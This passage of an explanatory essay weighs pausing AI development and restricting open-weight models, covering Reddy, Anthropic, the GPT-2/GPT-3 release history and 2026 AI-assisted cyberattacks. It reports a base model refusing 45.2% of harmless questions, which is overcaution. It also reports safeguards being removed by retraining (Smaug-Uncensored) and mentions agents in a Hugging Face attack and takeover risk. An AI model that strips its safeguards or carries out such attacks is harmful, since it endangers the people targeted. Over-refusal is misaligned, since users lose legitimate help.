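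The denial deals with a ban, whereas Sacks's original charge was about regulation more broadly. All three of Amodei's measures would also hinder Anthropic's cheaper rivals. However, the exemption addresses the complaint about start-ups fairly directly. It would not help developers whose open models are close to the frontier, such as Moonshot. Alexander points out that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Amodei praised only those without dangerous capabilities. A mandatory test could therefore become a ban in practice for the strongest open models.

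### The safety case for limits on open weights

Even so, a rule that is hard on open-weight developers might be justified. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how governments treat these models, gives the central reason: nobody can recall a model after its release, and users can get round its safeguards by training it further. The companies behind the July letter concede that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. A pause could delay the next model but would not recall those already released.

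Abacus.AI has shown how easily safeguards can be removed. Its *Open-Source Generative AI* page lists Smaug-Uncensored, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B that the company trained to stop refusing requests. The retrained model refused 2.3% of harmless questions that look risky, down from 45.2%, and answered far more politically censored questions factually, which are real benefits. Its score on a test of graduate-level science hardly changed. The company also warns that the model has no firm refusals left, so anyone who offers it to the public needs to add a separate safety layer. This model is fairly small, but someone could retrain a much more dangerous one in the same way.

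The letter's signatories answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that more people will find a model's flaws if they can inspect it. Amodei doubts this holds in biology, where an attacker might make a weapon quickly while a defence takes years. Alexander also expects trouble from open models, but he would wait for a limited first disaster to persuade governments, partly because the closed laboratories' lead should give some warning. His plan depends on that disaster being limited, and he admits that AI could improve too fast for this to hold.

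Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that reviewed Anthropic's proposals, considered the company's cybersecurity concerns credible but said that restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers. Tech Policy Press published the counterargument that a ban could still reach the websites and cloud services where most people get open-weight models, though not those abroad. The best case is therefore for limiting only models that fail a specific test of dangerous capability. A rule covering every open-weight model would give up most of the benefits Reddy describes for little extra safety.

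### Interests on every side

Reddy has a commercial interest in this debate. Her company, Abacus.AI, charges about $10 a month for access to more than a hundred models, including the latest closed ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 10 September 2026 it announced three open-weight models (*Abacus.AI Launches the Smaug Line of Open-Weight Models* (2026)). According to *Introducing the Smaug Line*, the company made them by further training three Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and Kimi K3. A ban on Chinese open weights would directly hurt this business. A pause in frontier development would hurt it less, because open models could keep catching up.

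The other parties have interests too. Anthropic sells closed models. Nvidia sells chips for running open ones, and many of the letter's other signatories sell computing services or build products on models they did not train. Support for openness can also be self-interested. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that companies can use open-sourcing, along with safety evaluations, to shift regulators' attention from binding law to voluntary standards.

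None of this settles who is right. If having an interest were enough to defeat an argument, Reddy's case for open models and Anthropic's case for testing would both fail, as would nearly everything else the industry has said about a pause. Many of the claims can be checked without trusting the person who made them. Reddy stood to gain from better open models, but her forecast about them still came true on public benchmarks. Microsoft and its co-signatories had strong reason to play down the fact that released weights cannot be recalled, so their admission of it is especially good evidence. Interests matter more when a claim rests only on someone's word, as do Amodei's statement that protection from competition was never his goal and Sacks's claim that it was.

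## What delay would cost, and whether past alarms were false

Reddy made a checkable claim about GPT-3, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2020. In a post that KDnuggets reprinted, she wrote that "three years ago" OpenAI refused to release GPT-3 as open source because it considered the model "too dangerous". She added that models ten times as powerful were now available to everyone and that there had "literally been no danger whatsoever". The profile gives no date for the post, but the wording suggests 2023. She made the same point to GeekWire in early 2026, adding that "the sky hasn't fallen".

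If the alarm about GPT-3 was false, later alarms deserve less trust, and a pause based on them might give up benefits to avoid a danger that doesn't exist.

### What OpenAI said about GPT-2 and GPT-3

The history begins in February 2019, when OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it had trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but would release only a much smaller version. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. These harms are far milder than the loss of control that worried the signatories of the 2023 letter. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It also knew that some researchers could build an equivalent model, so holding GPT-2 back could only delay such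 misuse.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages over nine months while outside researchers studied them. In a Cornell survey, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. In August 2019, OpenAI predicted that the problems of large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time". When it published the full model that November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but it expected misuse to become more likely as such models' output became more reliable and coherent.

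OpenAI (2020) released GPT-3 differently, through an API that lets customers send text to a model running on the company's machines. It gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the models: sales would pay for research, most organisations could not afford to run models of that size, and the company could respond to misuse by cutting off access, which made an API feel "inherently safer". The phrase "too dangerous to release" comes from press coverage of GPT-2, which The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described at the time. OpenAI did not say this about GPT-3.

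Reddy conflates the two episodes. She is right that OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed and gave safety as a reason, but she leaves out the commercial reasons, which would have supported her argument. In October 2022 Sam Altman emailed OpenAI's board about releasing a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to release it "before Stability or someone else does", because this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to raise money. It is hard to believe that he still thought a model at that level was too dangerous to give away. The email was disclosed in the *Musk v. Altman* lawsuit, and Willison (2026) reproduced part of it.

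Calling GPT-2 a "false alarm" is less fair, because OpenAI had a specific worry, spent nine months checking it, found little misuse and released the model.

### What a harmless model shows about a stronger one

Suppose language models become dangerous only above some level of capability. GPT-3's harmlessness then shows that this level is above GPT-3, but not how far above. GPT-3 would also have been harmless if no such level existed.

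A long run of harmless releases is better evidence. Each one rules out a slightly higher danger level and damages the credibility of anyone who predicted a disaster from that model. The run is most reassuring if capability grows in small steps, because each new model is then only slightly stronger than one that people have already used safely.

AI capability doesn't always grow gradually. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, said that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had observed. That was in April 2026, soon after Reddy's interview. By 1 December, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, which had no planted flaw for them to find. GPT-3's good behaviour is almost no evidence of how models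 like these will behave.

### Whether there has been "no danger"

Taken literally, Reddy's claim was doubtful within a year or so of the original post. OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to help with their operations. It argued that it could not have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. The technical point is correct, though OpenAI has a commercial interest in making it because it sells access to closed models.

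Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) describes the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which is evidence that stronger AI has brought some danger. Because the agents were OpenAI's own, the attack doesn't contradict Reddy's narrower claim about models that anyone can download.

Cybercrime is a better test of the narrower claim. As late as 22 September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in attacks. But by November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers were combining software that security professionals use to test defences with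 "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to other models. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission.

The agency's findings also partly support Reddy. The attackers exploited no weaknesses that were "new or novel", and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. For now, the attacks are also easy to detect. But AI made them faster, cheaper and more persistent, so an attacker can find a forgotten key in minutes when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

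So "no danger whatsoever" is wrong, though the damage from open models is still far from catastrophic. Reddy made both remarks before the events of summer and autumn 2026, so it would be unfair to judge her as if she had ignored them. The attacks also complicate the case for a pause, because a halt to training in September would not have stopped them. The attackers already had the models they needed, though a halt might have delayed the stronger models they will use next.

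### What people would lose by waiting

Reddy expects a great deal from AI, so she thinks people would lose a lot if it were delayed. KDnuggets presents her as hoping for a utopian society in which people do creative work instead of "mundane, compulsory tasks". She also complains that critics compare AI with perfection when they should compare it with people, who make mistakes and are often unreliable. Once a company has automated and tested a task, she says, a model "VASTLY outperforms any human". If she is right, a delay would leave people spending longer on dull work that AI could do better.

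Reddy's "any human" is an exaggeration, and she offers no evidence for it in the profile. But she is right to compare AI with people, because a pause that delays a better medical or legal tool leaves in place whatever mistakes people make without it.

Her hope also depends on who gets the income once machines do the work. She told GeekWire that the successful companies would be largely employee-owned, with each person supervising several agents. In the same interview, she and Tom White discussed teams of 10 to 20 people running multi-billion-dollar operations. Employee ownership would benefit the people on those teams but do little for the thousands the company no longer needs.

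In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Andrew Ng (2023), a prominent AI researcher and teacher, argued that the pause proposed in the 2023 letter would slow valuable work and do little good, because six months was unlikely to matter in a "decades-long journey toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most mental tasks). He also called the pause unworkable unless governments intervened, which he thought would be even worse for competition and innovation. He accepted that AI had real problems, including bias and job displacement, but thought that speculation about runaway systems distracted people from them.

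Ng's main example of AI's value was ChatGPT, which the letter would have left on the market. The signatories were asking people to wait longer for its successors, so during the delay people would have gone without only the improvements over what they already had, though these could still be large. Ng's other point, that six months would achieve little, depends on how far away AGI is. Reddy, quoted in her own profile, says some people expect it in under 18 months and others in decades. Six months is a third of 18 months but a negligible part of several decades.

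In 2026 one benefit of newer models was better defence against hackers. AI probably contributed to the record patching that Martin reported, though it is hard to say how much. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the strongest closed systems can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If only the closed laboratories paused, open models would catch up and defenders would lose some of that time, so part of the harm from delay would be reduced safety.

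### A break-even rule

A simple calculation shows how these costs compare with the possible gains. Let *b* be the benefit that a pause forgoes each month, *D* its length in months and *L* the size of the loss that it might prevent. The pause costs *b* × *D*. If it lowers the probability of the loss by *p*, its expected gain is *p* × *L*. It is worthwhile when the gain exceeds the cost:

*p* > *bD* / *L*

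Take a six-month pause and a catastrophe as bad as losing 1,200 months, or a century, of the benefit. The pause then has to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 6/1,200, which is 0.5 percentage points. Reducing it from 5% to 4% would be enough, and reducing it from 5% to 4.8% would not. These numbers are only illustrations, and the answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Length of pause | Loss worth 120 months of benefit | Loss worth 1,200 months | Loss worth 12,000 months |
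|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 points | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |
| 24 months | 20 points | 2 points | 0.2 points |

A pause has to be very effective to be worthwhile for someone who thinks the worst outcome is a bad decade, but only slightly effective for someone who fears human extinction. Ng and the signatories could therefore agree on the downsides of a pause and still disagree about whether to have one, because Ng thought the catastrophe was unlikely and a pause would do almost nothing to prevent it.

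A ban with no end date is harder to justify under this rule. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% and the loss would be as bad as 1,200 months of delay, even a halt that removed the danger completely would justify at most 60 months of waiting. Supporters of a longer ban need to believe that the risk is higher, that the loss is greater or that people would give up less by waiting.

Counting everything AI does today overstates the monthly benefit, since people would keep their existing tools during a pause. But if a pause delays all later progress by six months, the eventual loss is six months of AI's benefits at their mature level, which may be far greater than its benefits now. The rule also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them, so it doesn't distinguish between patients who get a treatment six months late and those who die before it arrives.

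The most serious omission is the possibility that delay would increase the danger, for instance by letting a less careful rival take the lead. In that case *p* is negative, and no pause is worthwhile, however little is lost by waiting. Nobody has measured *p* for any proposed pause, and people who disagree about a pause often disagree about whether *p* is positive.

### What the extra time is for

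In September 2026 Bernie Sanders quoted AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel's description of the Hugging Face agents while calling for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Patel replied that pausing right away would "increase the risk of AI takeover", and asked, "Pause to do what?" He warned that a global pause might be hard to sustain, and that computing infrastructure would keep building up during it. If developers could not train on that hardware until the pause ended, they might then make a larger and less predictable jump than if they had never stopped.

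According to Tech Times UK, Patel would support a pause to make sure that the AIs about to start an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI, were well monitored, reliably aligned with human aims and able to align their successors. He wants to save the pause for when researchers can learn the most from it.

His question is a good test of a temporary pause. The 2023 letter's answer was shared safety protocols, but six months was too short for most of the work it proposed, as the institute admitted. The question is a weaker objection to a ban on superintelligence, because Sanders is not seeking time to build it later. He proposes prison sentences of up to 20 years for people who break the law.

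Patel's plan requires somebody to recognise the right moment to pause, which is difficult. AISI's April results suggest that capability can jump from one model to the next, and companies will be least willing to stop when their systems are about to become much more valuable. Stopping a year too early would waste some of the benefit, but a pause that comes even a month too late may achieve nothing. Even someone who agrees with Patel that now is the wrong time has reason to want inspectors and international agreements in place beforehand, since nobody could arrange them in the few weeks between a worrying test result and the next training run.
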